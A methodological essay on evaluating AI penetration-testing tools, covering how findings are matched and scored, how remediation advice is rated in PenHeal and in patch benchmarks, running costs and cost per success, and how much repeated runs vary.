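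If a tool reports the same weak password three times in different words, a careless scorer will count three finds. The scorer has to merge duplicate reports before counting, which means deciding when two descriptions refer to the same flaw.

Coverage also ignores severity. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, add a severity score that gives each listed flaw points according to its CVSS score:

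- 0.1 to 3.9: 3 points
- 4.0 to 6.9: 15 points
- 7.0 to 8.9: 30 points
- 9.0 to 10.0: 50 points

One critical flaw is then worth more than sixteen minor ones. Conde and colleagues acknowledge that other point values would be just as legitimate. Whatever the values, it helps to set the severity ratings in the reference list instead of taking them from the tool, because a tool's ratings can vary between runs. PentestChain reported 34 CVEs in each of its four runs on Metasploitable2, but it classed 22 of them as high severity in two runs and 15 in the other two.

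### Matching a tool's reports to the list

Someone also has to decide whether a report and a list entry describe the same flaw. This is easy if both have the same CVE number, but harder if the tool reports "unsafe database access" and the entry is "default PostgreSQL password". Conde and colleagues, most of whom work at the Portuguese security company Ethiack, have published the most detailed method for matching reports to entries. They tested it on three vulnerable web applications, not on Metasploitable2.

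First, security researchers write a reference list that gives each flaw a name, a category and a description. An entry that is too general will match almost any report of that type, while one that is too specific will exclude a tool that found the same flaw by another route. The three reference lists have 108 entries in total.

Next, a language model judge compares each of the tool's reports with every entry. It may match one report to several entries, or several reports to one entry.

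Finally, ordinary software pairs reports with entries, using each at most once and making as many pairs as possible. A paired report is a correct find. A report that matched an entry but was left unpaired is a duplicate, and one that matched no entry is a false positive. An unpaired entry is a flaw the tool missed.

Suppose a tool reports a "weak database password", which could mean either MySQL or PostgreSQL, and then a "default PostgreSQL password". If the software matched the first report to the PostgreSQL entry, the second would look like a duplicate. To get the most pairs, it matches the first report to MySQL and the second to PostgreSQL, and the tool gets credit for both. That count is right if the tool found both passwords, but one too high if it found only the PostgreSQL password and reported it twice. The method resolves doubts in the tool's favour, so it works well only if the reports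 and entries are specific.

Conde and colleagues checked the judge against 50 reports that security researchers had already assessed, half of them correct and half false. The model they chose, GPT-5.4 Mini, made about one mistake on average, usually by marking a correct finding as a duplicate. This is encouraging, but the test was small and probably too easy, because the 25 correct reports all matched different entries and the sample therefore contained no real duplicates.

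Experts also periodically review the reports that matched nothing on the list and add any real flaws to it. The tools are then rescored automatically. One of the three applications was designed as a challenge in which the only goal is to retrieve a secret string. Ethiack's *AI Pentesting Benchmarks Are So Bad, We Made a New One* reports that this application contains 18 validated flaws, which are ignored when scoring is based only on retrieving the string.

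Regular review would address much of Happe and Cito's complaint about Metasploitable2. But scores from before and after an update are not comparable unless the researchers rescore the old results, so they need to state which version of the list they used. And a list expanded with the tools' findings will still lack the flaws that neither the tools nor the experts have noticed, which makes recall look better than it is.

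Ethiack has a commercial interest in these results, since its own tool leads on both F1 and recall. The company admits that readers should distrust such a claim and has published the method and the lists so that others can check it. Its results for other companies' tools are easier to trust. Among those tools, Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool, had the best F1, with a precision of 81%. No tool found all the flaws in a single run.

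### Giving credit for sub-tasks

All of these measures leave out unfinished work. Scoring by sub-task or milestone gives partial credit for it, which helps developers see where a tool gets stuck. Researchers often take the sub-tasks or milestones from a published solution.

However, such a solution describes only one route. Happe and Cito observe that this kind of scoring assumes an attack follows a single sequence of steps, whereas real attacks branch, run in parallel and reach the same result in different ways. This matters a great deal on Metasploitable2, where nearly every service is a way in.

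Imagine a list of five milestones based on the FTP backdoor:

1. Find the open ports.
2. Identify the version of the FTP server.
3. Connect that version with the backdoor.
4. Gain full control through the backdoor.
5. Read a protected file.

A tool that gets full control through the remote-login service and then reads the file completes only the first and last milestones, so it scores 40% even though it fully succeeded. A tool that follows the FTP route but fails to break in scores 60%.

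Happe and Cito recommend defining sub-tasks by their results. In this example, the milestones could be a correct list of ports, full control by any route, and the contents of the file. The first tool would then score 100% and the second 33%. They also recommend stating each sub-task's prerequisites and the sub-tasks it makes possible. The scorer can then avoid penalising a tool for skipping a step its route did not require.

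Someone still has to read the record of a run to score result-based milestones, and language models are less reliable at this than Ethiack's small test might suggest. *PentestJudge* (Caldwell, 2025) compared the verdicts of language models with those of human experts on whether a tool's actions met a set of operating requirements. The best model reached an F1 score of 0.83, and models with similar overall scores struggled with different kinds of requirement. Sub-task scores from an automatic judge therefore need a human check on at least a sample of the runs, especially if the tools are only a few points apart.

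## What does a remediation score measure?

A list of flaws is useful to a company only if it leads to repairs. Huang and Zhu report that PenHeal's proposed fixes scored higher than the baselines' on effectiveness and lower on remediation cost, which is the effort and disruption of applying a fix. Both scores are GPT-4's ratings of the written advice, and nobody checked whether the fixes worked.

### How PenHeal scores a fix

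PenHeal proposes several fixes for each flaw, and a component called the Evaluator rates them. Its instructions are to suppose that the fix is in place and rate how much it helps. The rating, called the fix's value, is based on the flaw's CVSS score:

- A fix that completely removes the flaw gets the full CVSS score, so fixing a flaw rated 9.0 is worth 9.0.
- A partial fix gets a percentage of the CVSS score, and the model chooses the percentage.
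- An irrelevant fix gets zero.
- A fix that makes the flaw worse gets a negative percentage.
- A fix for several flaws gets the sum of their CVSS scores.

The negative values and the sums can put a value outside the 0 to 10 range that Huang and Zhu give for effectiveness.

The Evaluator also gives each fix a cost. Users can set their own costs, but the default has three levels. The cost is 2 for a free patch, a settings change or a simple command; 5 for writing a script, buying something or taking some risk; and 10 for stopping a service, shutting down the system or risking serious disruption.

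The optimisation algorithm then picks the fixes with the highest total value that the budget allows. Huang and Zhu give an example in which the only flaw is in Samba, the file-sharing service, and the budget is 3:

| Proposed fix | Cost | Value | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Update Samba | 2 | 9 | Tied for first place |
| Configure the firewall | 2 | 9 | Tied for first place |
| Perform regular security audits | 2 | 3 | Rejected, value too low |
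| Shut down Samba | 10 | 9 | Rejected, over budget |

PenHeal can adopt only one fix per flaw, so it chooses between the update and the firewall at random.

The algorithm treats cost only as a limit. With a budget of 10, shutting down Samba would tie with updating it, even though the shutdown costs five times as much. This may have affected the main experiment, where the budget was 4 per flaw. If that limit had applied to each fix separately, only fixes costing 2 would have qualified, and the average would have been 2. The actual average was 3.33, which suggests that PenHeal pooled the budget across flaws, so that low-cost fixes for some left room for a high-cost fix for another.

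Scoring fixes this way has practical advantages. It takes only some extra calls to a model and doesn't require administrator access to the target. It also penalises advice that would secure the target by making it useless. Shutting down every service, for example, would stop nearly every attack on Metasploitable2, and a score based on security alone would reward it. When Huang and Zhu removed the Evaluator, PenHeal recommended many costly or ineffective measures, including unnecessary shutdowns and audits.

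### Nobody applied the fixes

Huang and Zhu define effectiveness as the drop in the system's total vulnerability score after the fixes. But PenHeal runs on the attacker's machine and does not change the target, so they never observed that drop. They acknowledge this and leave applying the fixes to future work.

Advice can be specific and still fix nothing. PenHeal's instructions for proposing fixes require exact commands, and list "sudo apt update" as better than "Update the system". On Ubuntu, that command refreshes the list of available software but doesn't install any updates.

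Metasploitable2 also runs a 2008 edition of Ubuntu whose standard support ended in 2013, so even a correct update command probably would not install a repaired version of Samba. An administrator might have to build a newer version by hand or replace the operating system, and either would be too much work for the lowest cost level.

The firewall fix's scores may also be too favorable. If the firewall blocks everyone from Samba, users lose access to their shared files, as they would in a shutdown, so a cost of 2 is too low. If it lets some computers through, an attacker on one of them can still exploit the flaw, so a value of 9 is too high. Someone would have to apply the rule and test it to find out which problem it has.

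### The same model scores and selects

The comparison with the baselines, PentestGPT and GPT-4, favours PenHeal. The Evaluator scored the fixes from all three tools, but only PenHeal could use it to discard fixes that scored poorly.

Huang and Zhu's ablation study shows how much this matters. They removed three parts of PenHeal, one at a time, to see what each contributed. The parts were the Evaluator, the prompt to carry on as if known flaws did not exist, and the knowledge base of two penetration-testing books.

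| Version of PenHeal | Coverage | Effectiveness | Cost | Overall, as published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 5.67 | 7.6 | 3.33 | 9.87 |
| Without the prompt to ignore known flaws | 1.67 | 8.13 | 3 | 6.8 |
| Without the knowledge base | 2.33 | 8.2 | 2 | 8.53 |
| Without the Evaluator | 5.67 | 6.21 | 6.4 | 5.48 |

Without the Evaluator, PenHeal's fixes have an average cost score of 6.4, between GPT-4's 6.13 and PentestGPT's 7.13. Its lead over PentestGPT in effectiveness shrinks by about three quarters, from 1.86 points to 0.47. Most of PenHeal's advantage in remediation therefore comes from selecting among proposed fixes rather than writing better ones.

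Selection is useful because few administrators want to sort through a long list of suggestions. But using the same ratings to select the fixes and to score them inflates the result. If the Evaluator overrates some fixes and underrates others at random, the algorithm will tend to pick the overrated ones, and their inflated ratings will count towards PenHeal's final score. The errors should roughly cancel out for the baselines, which keep all their fixes.

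The budget helps PenHeal too. With a pooled budget of 4 per flaw and one fix for each flaw, its average cost cannot exceed 4. The baselines had no such limit. A fairer comparison would apply the same selection and budget to every tool's fixes, then have a different judge score them.

### Finding fewer flaws can improve the score

Removing the knowledge base cut PenHeal's coverage by 59%, from 5.67 to 2.33. Both of its remediation scores still improved, with effectiveness rising from 7.6 to 8.2 and cost falling from 3.33 to 2. Removing the prompt to ignore known flaws had a similar effect.

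This can happen because both scores are averages per recommendation. If a tool finds one flaw, with a CVSS score of 9.8, and proposes a complete fix at a cost of 2, its effectiveness is 9.8. If it also finds a flaw rated 5.0 and proposes a complete fix at the same cost, its effectiveness drops to 7.4, even though the company is better off with both fixes.

The tool's overall score can drop as well. Huang and Zhu evidently calculated it as a plain sum, which for a ten-entry list gives 1 + 9.8 − 2 = 8.8 with one find and 2 + 7.4 − 2 = 7.4 with two.

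Huang and Zhu used averages so that the number of recommendations would not affect the score. This is reasonable, since a tool could otherwise raise its total by adding extra recommendations. A total that counts at most one fix per flaw would also prevent this, and it would give tools credit for repairing more of the machine. The table below estimates such totals by multiplying the published averages for coverage and effectiveness, assuming one fix for every flaw found.

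| Version of PenHeal | Average value per fix | Estimated total value per run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 7.6 | 43.1 |
| Without the knowledge base | 8.2 | 19.1 |
| Without the prompt to ignore known flaws | 8.13 | 13.6 |

The complete version does more than twice as well as either of the others by this measure. The same estimate can't be made for the baselines because they may have proposed several fixes for the same flaw.

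### Severity is not risk

The value of a fix also shares the limits of CVSS. The CVSS score in a public database reflects how much damage a flaw could do and how hard it is to exploit, but not what a particular machine is used for, who can reach it or what the company would lose in an attack. A flaw has the same published score on a hospital's patient database as on an isolated practice machine, so PenHeal would give a complete fix the same value on both. A company might sensibly repair a flaw rated 7 on its payment server before one rated 10 on a spare computer.

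PentestChain, from Patel and Almaiah, ranks flaws using the CVSS score, whether a US government catalogue lists the flaw as exploited in real attacks, and whether attack code is publicly available. The last two factors help indicate how likely an attack is, but the ranking still doesn't account for what the organisation stands to lose.

For flaws without a published score, such as bad passwords, PenHeal has GPT-3.5 describe the flaw in a standard format, and a calculator turns the description into a score. The value of a complete fix for these flaws depends on the weaker model's description.

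### What PentestChain's fix plans show

Patel and Almaiah count fixes instead of scoring them. PentestChain produced 13, 13 and 14 "fix plans" in the three Metasploitable2 runs for which they report a count. Each plan includes a risk rating, the steps of the fix and a command to check the result.

The count shows only that the tool wrote the plans. It also fits poorly with the paper's claim that PentestChain generated a fix for every detected service, because each run had 26 services and only about half as many plans. According to an appendix, each service with a ranked finding got a plan, which would explain the difference.

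Patel and Almaiah also say they verified fixes through the sessions PentestChain held open on the target. However, they do not report how many fixes were applied or how many attacks failed afterwards, and they list a system for applying and verifying fixes as future work, so it is unclear what they verified.

Their example plan also shows why checking that an attack has stopped working isn't enough. For the file-transfer backdoor, the plan is to remove or upgrade the program and block its port, then scan for the backdoor. If an administrator removes the program, the scan will find no backdoor, but users will no longer be able to transfer files.

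### Can a language model judge a fix?

Huang and Zhu do not compare the Evaluator's ratings with those of human experts. Other researchers have tested model judges on patches, which are changes to a program's source code. Judging patches is related to judging advice about passwords or firewalls, but it is a different task.

Results from using language models to judge fixes are mixed. *SoK*, a survey of language models in vulnerability research (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), cites a benchmark where a model judge agreed with a careful human reading on 85% of fixes for known CVEs. In *PATCHEVAL*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found a model judge unreliable because it often overlooked grammar errors in the code and mistook superficial similarities to the correct fix for correctness. They relied on running tests instead.

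Human raters don't agree very well either. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), another survey, describes research in which people who assessed patches independently agreed at only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. With a shared rubric, agreement between pairs of raters rose to between 0.53 and 0.84. A model drafted the rubric for each bug and two experts refined it. Each rubric set out the bug's cause, what a fix had to do, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable solutions.

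*Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested a model judge with rubrics of this kind. Human raters were unanimous on 81 of 115 patches before discussing their disagreements. The model's agreement with the human consensus was moderate to substantial. One source of disagreement was whether to accept patches with unnecessary changes.

PenHeal's Evaluator had general rules for value and cost, but no expert-written rubric for each flaw. A newer model with good rubrics would probably give more reliable ratings. It could still miss problems that appear only when someone applies a fix.

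### Benchmarks that apply the fix

Several recent benchmarks do apply fixes. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 real vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. The tool edits the program's code. The evaluation software then restarts the services with the new code, checks that the server and database are healthy, runs the program's tests, and repeats a known attack. The fix succeeds only if the checks pass and the attack fails.

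One of the vulnerabilities let users delete other organisations' projects. A successful fix added a condition so that users could delete only their own organisation's projects. Disabling deletion would also have stopped the attack, but it would probably have failed the tests, which covered a project's normal lifecycle.

The eight tools fixed between 35% and 90% of the vulnerabilities, with up to three attempts per task. Zhang and colleagues warn that a fix could pass and still be incomplete or break something else, because the hand-written attacks and checks could not cover everything.

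Scores on such tests have risen quickly. In 2025, Wei and colleagues used security and functionality tests for 230 CVEs, and their best tool fixed 23% of them. Lbath and colleagues cite results in which three newer models fixed between 80% and 84% on a July 2026 version of the benchmark.

These high scores depend partly on how strict the tests are. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, tested 11 tools on 213 vulnerabilities in programs written in C and C++. They first repeated the original attack. They then used automatically generated variants of it, typically dozens per flaw. Finally, they ran the project's own tests and compared the program's output on harmless inputs with that of a correctly repaired version. The top three tools stopped the original attack almost every time but solved fewer than 60% of the tasks:

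| Tool and model | Stopped the original attack | Also stopped the variants | Also kept normal behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |

Checking only the original attack inflated the success rate by a factor of 1.83 on average across all 11 tools. The inflation is probably smaller for ordinary flaws, because Shen and colleagues chose cases where the cause lies away from where the program crashes. In such cases, a tool that adds a check at the crash site can stop the original attack without fixing the cause.

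Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, found a similar gap without selecting for such cases. They collected 112 past bugs from 84 projects and repeated each attack ten times, since some attacks work only occasionally. They also ran each project's existing tests and the tests its developers added when fixing the bug.

| Model | Stopped the attack | Passed existing tests | Passed the developers' added tests |
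| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Even with Opus 4.7, about a third of the patches that stopped the attack failed the developers' tests. In one example, a PHP function crashed on certain combinations of numbers and other types of data. The developers' fix still accepted valid mixtures of numbers and text. Another patch stopped the crash and passed the existing tests but rejected some of those valid mixtures.

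The developers' tests can also be too strict, since they reflect one team's idea of how the program should behave. The scoring software can make mistakes too. Le and colleagues describe a correct patch that failed because the tool had edited the same test file as the developers.

A fix can fail by leaving the attack possible or by breaking the program, and it helps to report these failures separately, as *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) does for flaws in software with a built-in language model. Depending on the tool, 27.1% to 44.4% of failed repairs left the attack partly possible, and 11.3% to 24.8% stopped the attack but damaged normal functions. PenHeal's single value score would not show which failure had occurred.

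Human fixes are imperfect too. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes from before these tools existed, in which about 7% did not fully remove the vulnerability. They also report that only 0.53% of the fixes from OpenAI's Defense Factory, a system that produces fixes for selected partners, had to be withdrawn. This low rate suggests that the fixes rarely cause serious disruption, but it doesn't show that the flaws are gone, because a fix that leaves a flaw in place may cause no disruption.

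Researchers could test fixes on Metasploitable2 in much the same way. They could apply one fix to a fresh copy of the machine, restart it, repeat the attack with some variants, and then try to use the service as an ordinary user would. In the Samba example, the audit would fail because the attack would still work, and the shutdown would fail because nobody could open the shared files. The update and the firewall rule would each pass only if it blocked the attacks and left the shared files accessible.

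## What does a run cost, and what do cost figures leave out?

Papers on these tools use "cost" for both remediation cost, as in PenHeal's scores, and running cost (the money, tokens and time one run uses).

Ten of the 18 evaluations in Happe and Cito's survey give a running cost in dollars, and PenHeal's is not one of them. Happe and Cito write in their results section that eight papers counted tokens, but in their discussion that half of the ten did, which would be five.

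### From tokens to dollars

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, and they charge more for output than for input. For one provider, the formula is:

Running cost = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

If a tool uses several providers, researchers add up the amounts.

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues tested a GPT-4 tool on 15 publicly known flaws. An average run used 347,000 input tokens at $10 per million and 1,700 output tokens at $30 per million, which comes to $3.47 + $0.05 = $3.52. Input makes up most of the cost because the harness passes whole web pages and terminal logs to the model. With a reasoning model, output can cost more than input. In Happe and Cito's *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025), 70% of the money went on the output of OpenAI's o1 and 24%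 on its input.

Many providers now charge a third, lower price for "cached" input, which is text the model has already been sent. A harness usually resends much of the same text at every step, so this discount can cut the cost of a run. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) lists GPT-5's prices as $1.25 per million input tokens, $0.125 per million cached input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If 90% of a million input tokens are cached, the million costs $0.24 instead of $1.25.

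Ignoring these differences can produce very inaccurate estimates. Crosley, in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, discusses a figure of $12,500 for one attempt at a simulated network attack by Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Crosley calls this an upper limit on the cost because it is calculated by charging all 100 million tokens in the budget at the output rate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later put the cost of a run of that size at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Mythos costs five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, according to Bowley in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* At that ratio, a Mythos run with the same mix of tokens would cost about $425.

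### Tokens, dollars and minutes age differently

Dollar figures go out of date fastest. When *SecProbe* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, the model cost $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. At those prices, the tokens in Fang and colleagues' average run would cost 7 cents, about a fiftieth of the original bill. This only reprices the original tokens. A different model would take different steps and might split the same text into a different number of tokens. *LLMs as Hackers* (2023) also reprices its runs, using July 2025 prices.

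Token counts stay useful longer than dollar figures because anyone can multiply them by new prices, provided the paper lists input, cached input and output tokens separately. Dhakal and colleagues had to correct their own costs because their software had used a provisional price for GPT-5.2, and they could do so from the token counts they had recorded.

Happe and Cito argue that dollar figures make long-term comparison easier because prices keep changing. I think this works only if the paper also gives the prices and the date. Otherwise, a later reader can't tell whether a tool became more economical or its provider cut prices.

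How long a run takes depends on the computer, the load on the provider's servers and the time spent waiting for scans. A new graphics card might change the run time, but a price cut does not.

### PentestChain's zero

Patel and Almaiah recorded tokens and dollars for all four PentestChain runs on Metasploitable2, and time for three of them:

| Run | Tokens | Minutes | Calls to the local model | Paid to providers |
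| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 168,000 | Not recorded | 68 | $0 |
| 2 | 194,000 | 22.7 | 83 | $0 |
| 3 | 206,000 | 16.9 | 91 | $0 |
| 4 | 156,000 | 25.6 | 65 | $0 |
| Average | 181,000 | 21.7 | 76.8 | $0 |

The fastest of the three timed runs used the most tokens and the slowest used the fewest, so token counts appear to be a poor guide to how long a user will wait.

PentestChain's cost was zero because it used only local and free services, so every price in the formula was zero. Patel and Almaiah themselves describe the result as guaranteed by the configuration.

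They do not split the tokens into input and output, so we can only calculate limits on the saving. At GPT-5.6-Luna's prices, 181,000 tokens would cost 4 cents if they were all input and 22 cents if they were all output. Both are far below the $3.52 per run that Patel and Almaiah cite from Fang and colleagues. The saving could still matter at scale, since a company that tested 100 machines every day would save between about $1,300 and $7,900 a year.

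The zero cost figure also leaves out hardware, electricity and staff time. Electricity for PentestChain probably costs very little. A computer drawing 300 watts for 21.7 minutes would use less than 2 cents of electricity at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. On the same assumptions, Lewis and Kanta's 47-hour test of Qwen3 32B would use about $2 of electricity, so a slow local model can cost more than a cheap paid one.

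Staff time is harder to dismiss, because someone has to keep PentestChain's table of attacks up to date and deal with unreliable free services. Patel and Almaiah replaced two of these services during development, one after it tightened its limits and the other after about 30% of free calls failed at peak times.

They also describe their cost model as the first for AI-assisted penetration testing to treat dollars per test as a main measure, and they list PentestGPT's cost as not reported. But Happe and Cito's survey includes PentestGPT among the ten evaluations with dollar costs.

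### Cost per success

A tool that rarely succeeds can be expensive even if each run is cheap. The usual correction is:

Cost per success = average cost per run ÷ success rate

If one run in four succeeds, a user pays for four runs on average to get one success. Dividing the total bill by the number of successes gives the same cost per success.

In *RapidPen*, Nakatani (2025) tested a GPT-4o tool on an old Windows machine from HackTheBox. Runs cost about $0.30 to $0.60, and 6 out of 10 succeeded, so each success cost between $0.50 and $1.00. In those runs, the tool could consult records of successful attacks on another machine with the same flaw. Without the records, only 3 out of 10 runs succeeded. Nakatani breaks down the costs only for the runs with records. If the runs without them cost the same, a success would cost $1 to $2. The true figure is probably higher, because failed runs without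 the records tended to last longer.

Fang and colleagues calculate a cost of $8.80 per exploit by dividing the $3.52 cost of a run by the 40% success rate of single runs. Their headline success rate of 87% is the share of flaws that the tool exploited at least once in five runs (pass@5). Dividing by that rate would give $4.05, which is too low because it counts the successes of five runs but the cost of only one.

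They estimate that a human expert would cost $25 per flaw (half an hour at $50 an hour) and conclude that the tool is 2.8 times cheaper. Patel and Almaiah associate this ratio with the $3.52 cost per run, but it is based on the $8.80 cost per exploit.

The comparison also depends on telling the tool which flaw to exploit. Without the public description, it exploited only 1 of the 15 flaws in five tries each. The number of actions per run changed by only 14%, so it is reasonable to assume the same cost per run. The 75 runs would then cost $264. Between one and five of them succeeded, so each exploit would cost $53 to $264, well above $25, although a person would also need more time without the description.

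The AI security company Irregular makes the fullest case for this measure. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* gives results for a leading model on two of the company's own challenges:

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per run | Average cost of a successful run | Cost per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misused cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

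Irregular's point is that a success rate of 1.7% sounds like failure, but many people could afford $224.

Successful runs cost less because they stop at the goal, while failed runs can continue to the step limit, which was 100 for the first challenge and 1,000 for the second. A paper that reported only the cost of successful runs would give a figure of $7 for the second challenge, less than a hundredth of what a user should expect to pay.

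These figures may depend heavily on a few runs. One success in 24 runs would give a rate of 4.16%. If that is the source of the rate, a second success would have roughly halved the cost per success. With no successes, the cost per success is undefined. Irregular recommends reporting how much the testers spent before they stopped, since failure after $10,000 of tokens is much stronger evidence of inability than failure after $2.

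The spending limit affects the result too. AISI found that success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the token budget. Suppose a $1 budget gives 40% success and a $2 budget gives 50%. If every run spends its full budget, the cost per success rises from $2.50 to $4, even though the tool solves more tasks. To account for this, *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compares models at fixed cost levels.

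### What runs cost in 2026

The figures below are for models available around mid-2026. Newer models have since overtaken them, and none of the tests used Metasploitable2.

The most expensive runs are long simulated attacks on whole networks. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's costs for runs of 100 million tokens:

| Model | Cost of a 100-million-token run |
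| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | About $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | About $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |

On AISI's 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 performed similarly to Opus 4.5, so paying more brought little improvement. These runs can also be slow. Bowley reports that the best Opus 4.6 run took around ten hours and completed 22 of the 32 steps, work that would take a person about six hours.

Short tasks cost much less. Dhakal and colleagues ran three general coding tools, all with GPT-5, on 104 web challenges. The last column is calculated from the average number solved in two passes.

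| Tool | Cost of one pass | Solved in each pass | Cost per solved challenge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | $27.71 | 70 and 70 | $0.40 |
| OpenCode | $11.93 | 57 and 54 | $0.21 |
| Pi | $12.00 | 58 and 46 | $0.23 |

OpenCode has the lowest cost per success, but Codex solved about 14 more challenges per pass, at about $1.09 for each extra success. A buyer who wants to find more flaws might choose Codex despite its higher cost per success.

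*SecProbe* gives a similar price for testing coding tools on software vulnerabilities. Its team budgeted about $5,000 to run 353 tasks once with nine models and two harnesses, or roughly $0.79 per run.

### Failed attempts and false findings

Cost per success includes the price of tokens used in failed attempts but not the damage those attempts cause. Omitting damage is reasonable on Metasploitable2, which is easy to reset, but an unreliable attack can crash a live system. A tool that succeeds 5% of the time at $1 per run costs $20 per success, but it fails an average of 19 times before its first success. If one of those failures takes down a payment server, the outage would cost far more than $20.

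A failed attempt can also alert a system's defenders, who may then close the way in. Irregular acknowledges that its measure can mislead in such cases, where the chance of succeeding within a few attempts matters more.

*StealthBench* (2026) counts a success as "safe" only if a panel of three judge models also rates the tool's behavior acceptable. GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 each cost about $0.55 per safe success, Claude Opus 4.8 cost $1.08 and GPT-5.6 Sol cost $2.05. Opus 4.8 had the highest rate of safe successes, so a careful buyer might still prefer it.

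Most of these figures leave out people's time. *AutoPentest* reports an average of $9.62 per run for the language model, and one run made up almost half of the total bill. A person also checked the tool's commands for safety before the commands were run, and the $9.62 does not include that person's wages.

Checking the findings can cost more than producing them. Take the two invented tools from the discussion of precision, and suppose each report takes ten minutes to check. *LLMs as Hackers* uses $159 an hour as a conservative rate for a penetration tester. At that rate, tool A's 15 reports would cost about $400 to check, or $33 for each of its 12 real flaws. Tool B's 60 reports would cost $1,590, or $106 for each of its 15 real flaws. Tool B's three extra flaws would therefore cost about $400 each in checking time alone.

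## How many repeat runs are needed?

Published scores for these tools usually come from three to five runs, partly because each run takes time and money. That is enough to distinguish a tool that nearly always succeeds from one that nearly always fails. For tools in between, runs with the same settings can end very differently, so an average over a handful of them can be far from the tool's true success rate.

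### Why identical runs differ

A language model picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model should always pick the most likely token, but Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that runs still differ. They tested three open models in two harnesses on 500 software-repair tasks, running the full set ten times for each combination of model, harness and temperature, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The success rate of a given combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst passes. Setting the temperature to 0 never reduced the variation.

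Runs at temperature 0 can still differ because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how many requests they process together. Occasionally this changes which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice. In one pair of attempts at temperature 0, the first 93 tokens were the same. Then one attempt planned to search for a particular piece of code, and the other planned to check the source code generally. The first looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

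Scores can vary more between runs on long tasks, such as penetration tests. On one office-software task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), the same model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists sources of variation besides the model, such as retry rules, time limits and the outside systems a tool depends on. For example, a provider may reject requests at busy times. Exploits can also fail at random. Happe and Cito give the example of EternalBlue, an attack on a well-known Windows flaw, which often fails and sometimes crashes the target. After a crash, the tool cannot use that machine for later steps, so one unlucky attempt can ruin the rest of the run.

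Sometimes the settings differed between runs. PentestChain's runs on Metasploitable2 produced between 5 and 23 successful exploit actions, a range that Patel, Almaiah and colleagues attributed to the scan profile, the settings that determine how the tool scans. Because this range reflects both chance and changes of settings, it can't be used to estimate how much the tool varies by itself.

### Resetting both machines

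A target can also change between runs. Patel and colleagues ran PentestChain twice on a Windows 7 machine. The first run found 530 open ports and led to two confirmed exploits, while the second found 315 ports and led to none. They suspect the Windows firewall was in a different state.

Metasploitable2 is easy to restore from a saved copy, so changes made to the target in one run need not affect the next. It is easier to forget to reset the machine that the tool runs on, which may keep scan results, downloaded files and passwords from earlier runs. Some tools also deliberately store what worked, and such records doubled RapidPen's successes in Nakatani's test. If a tool builds up records like these during an experiment, its later runs are not repeats of the first.

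For a clean repeat, the researcher restores both machines from saved copies, starts a new conversation with the model, and checks that every service on the target is responding before the tool begins. Otherwise, the tool could appear to have missed a flaw in a service that was still starting up.

Conde and colleagues treat runs with and without memory of earlier results as separate experiments, because only the runs without memory show how much a tool's results vary by chance. Runs with memory are also worth measuring, since a company that tests the same system every month would probably want its tool to have that memory.

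### How many runs researchers do

Happe and Cito list the number of runs for each paper in their survey. Four papers give no number. The other 14 break down as follows:

| Runs per model | Papers |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2, including PenHeal |
| 5 | 8 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 |

The studies in Happe and Cito's survey used an average of 4.6 runs, with a median of 5. Happe and Cito recommend at least five runs based on these figures. Their recommendation reflects what other researchers do, and five runs are certainly better than one, but it is not based on a calculation of how many runs a given claim requires.

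Patel and colleagues plan such a calculation for the next stage of PentestChain's evaluation. They intend to run each configuration at least ten times, and they want enough data to detect a difference of 10 percentage points in success rate. Ten runs on a single target would be far too few. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 50% and 60% requires about 390 runs per tool. The plan looks better for a test set such as AutoPenBench, where ten runs on each of 33 tasks would give 330 attempts.

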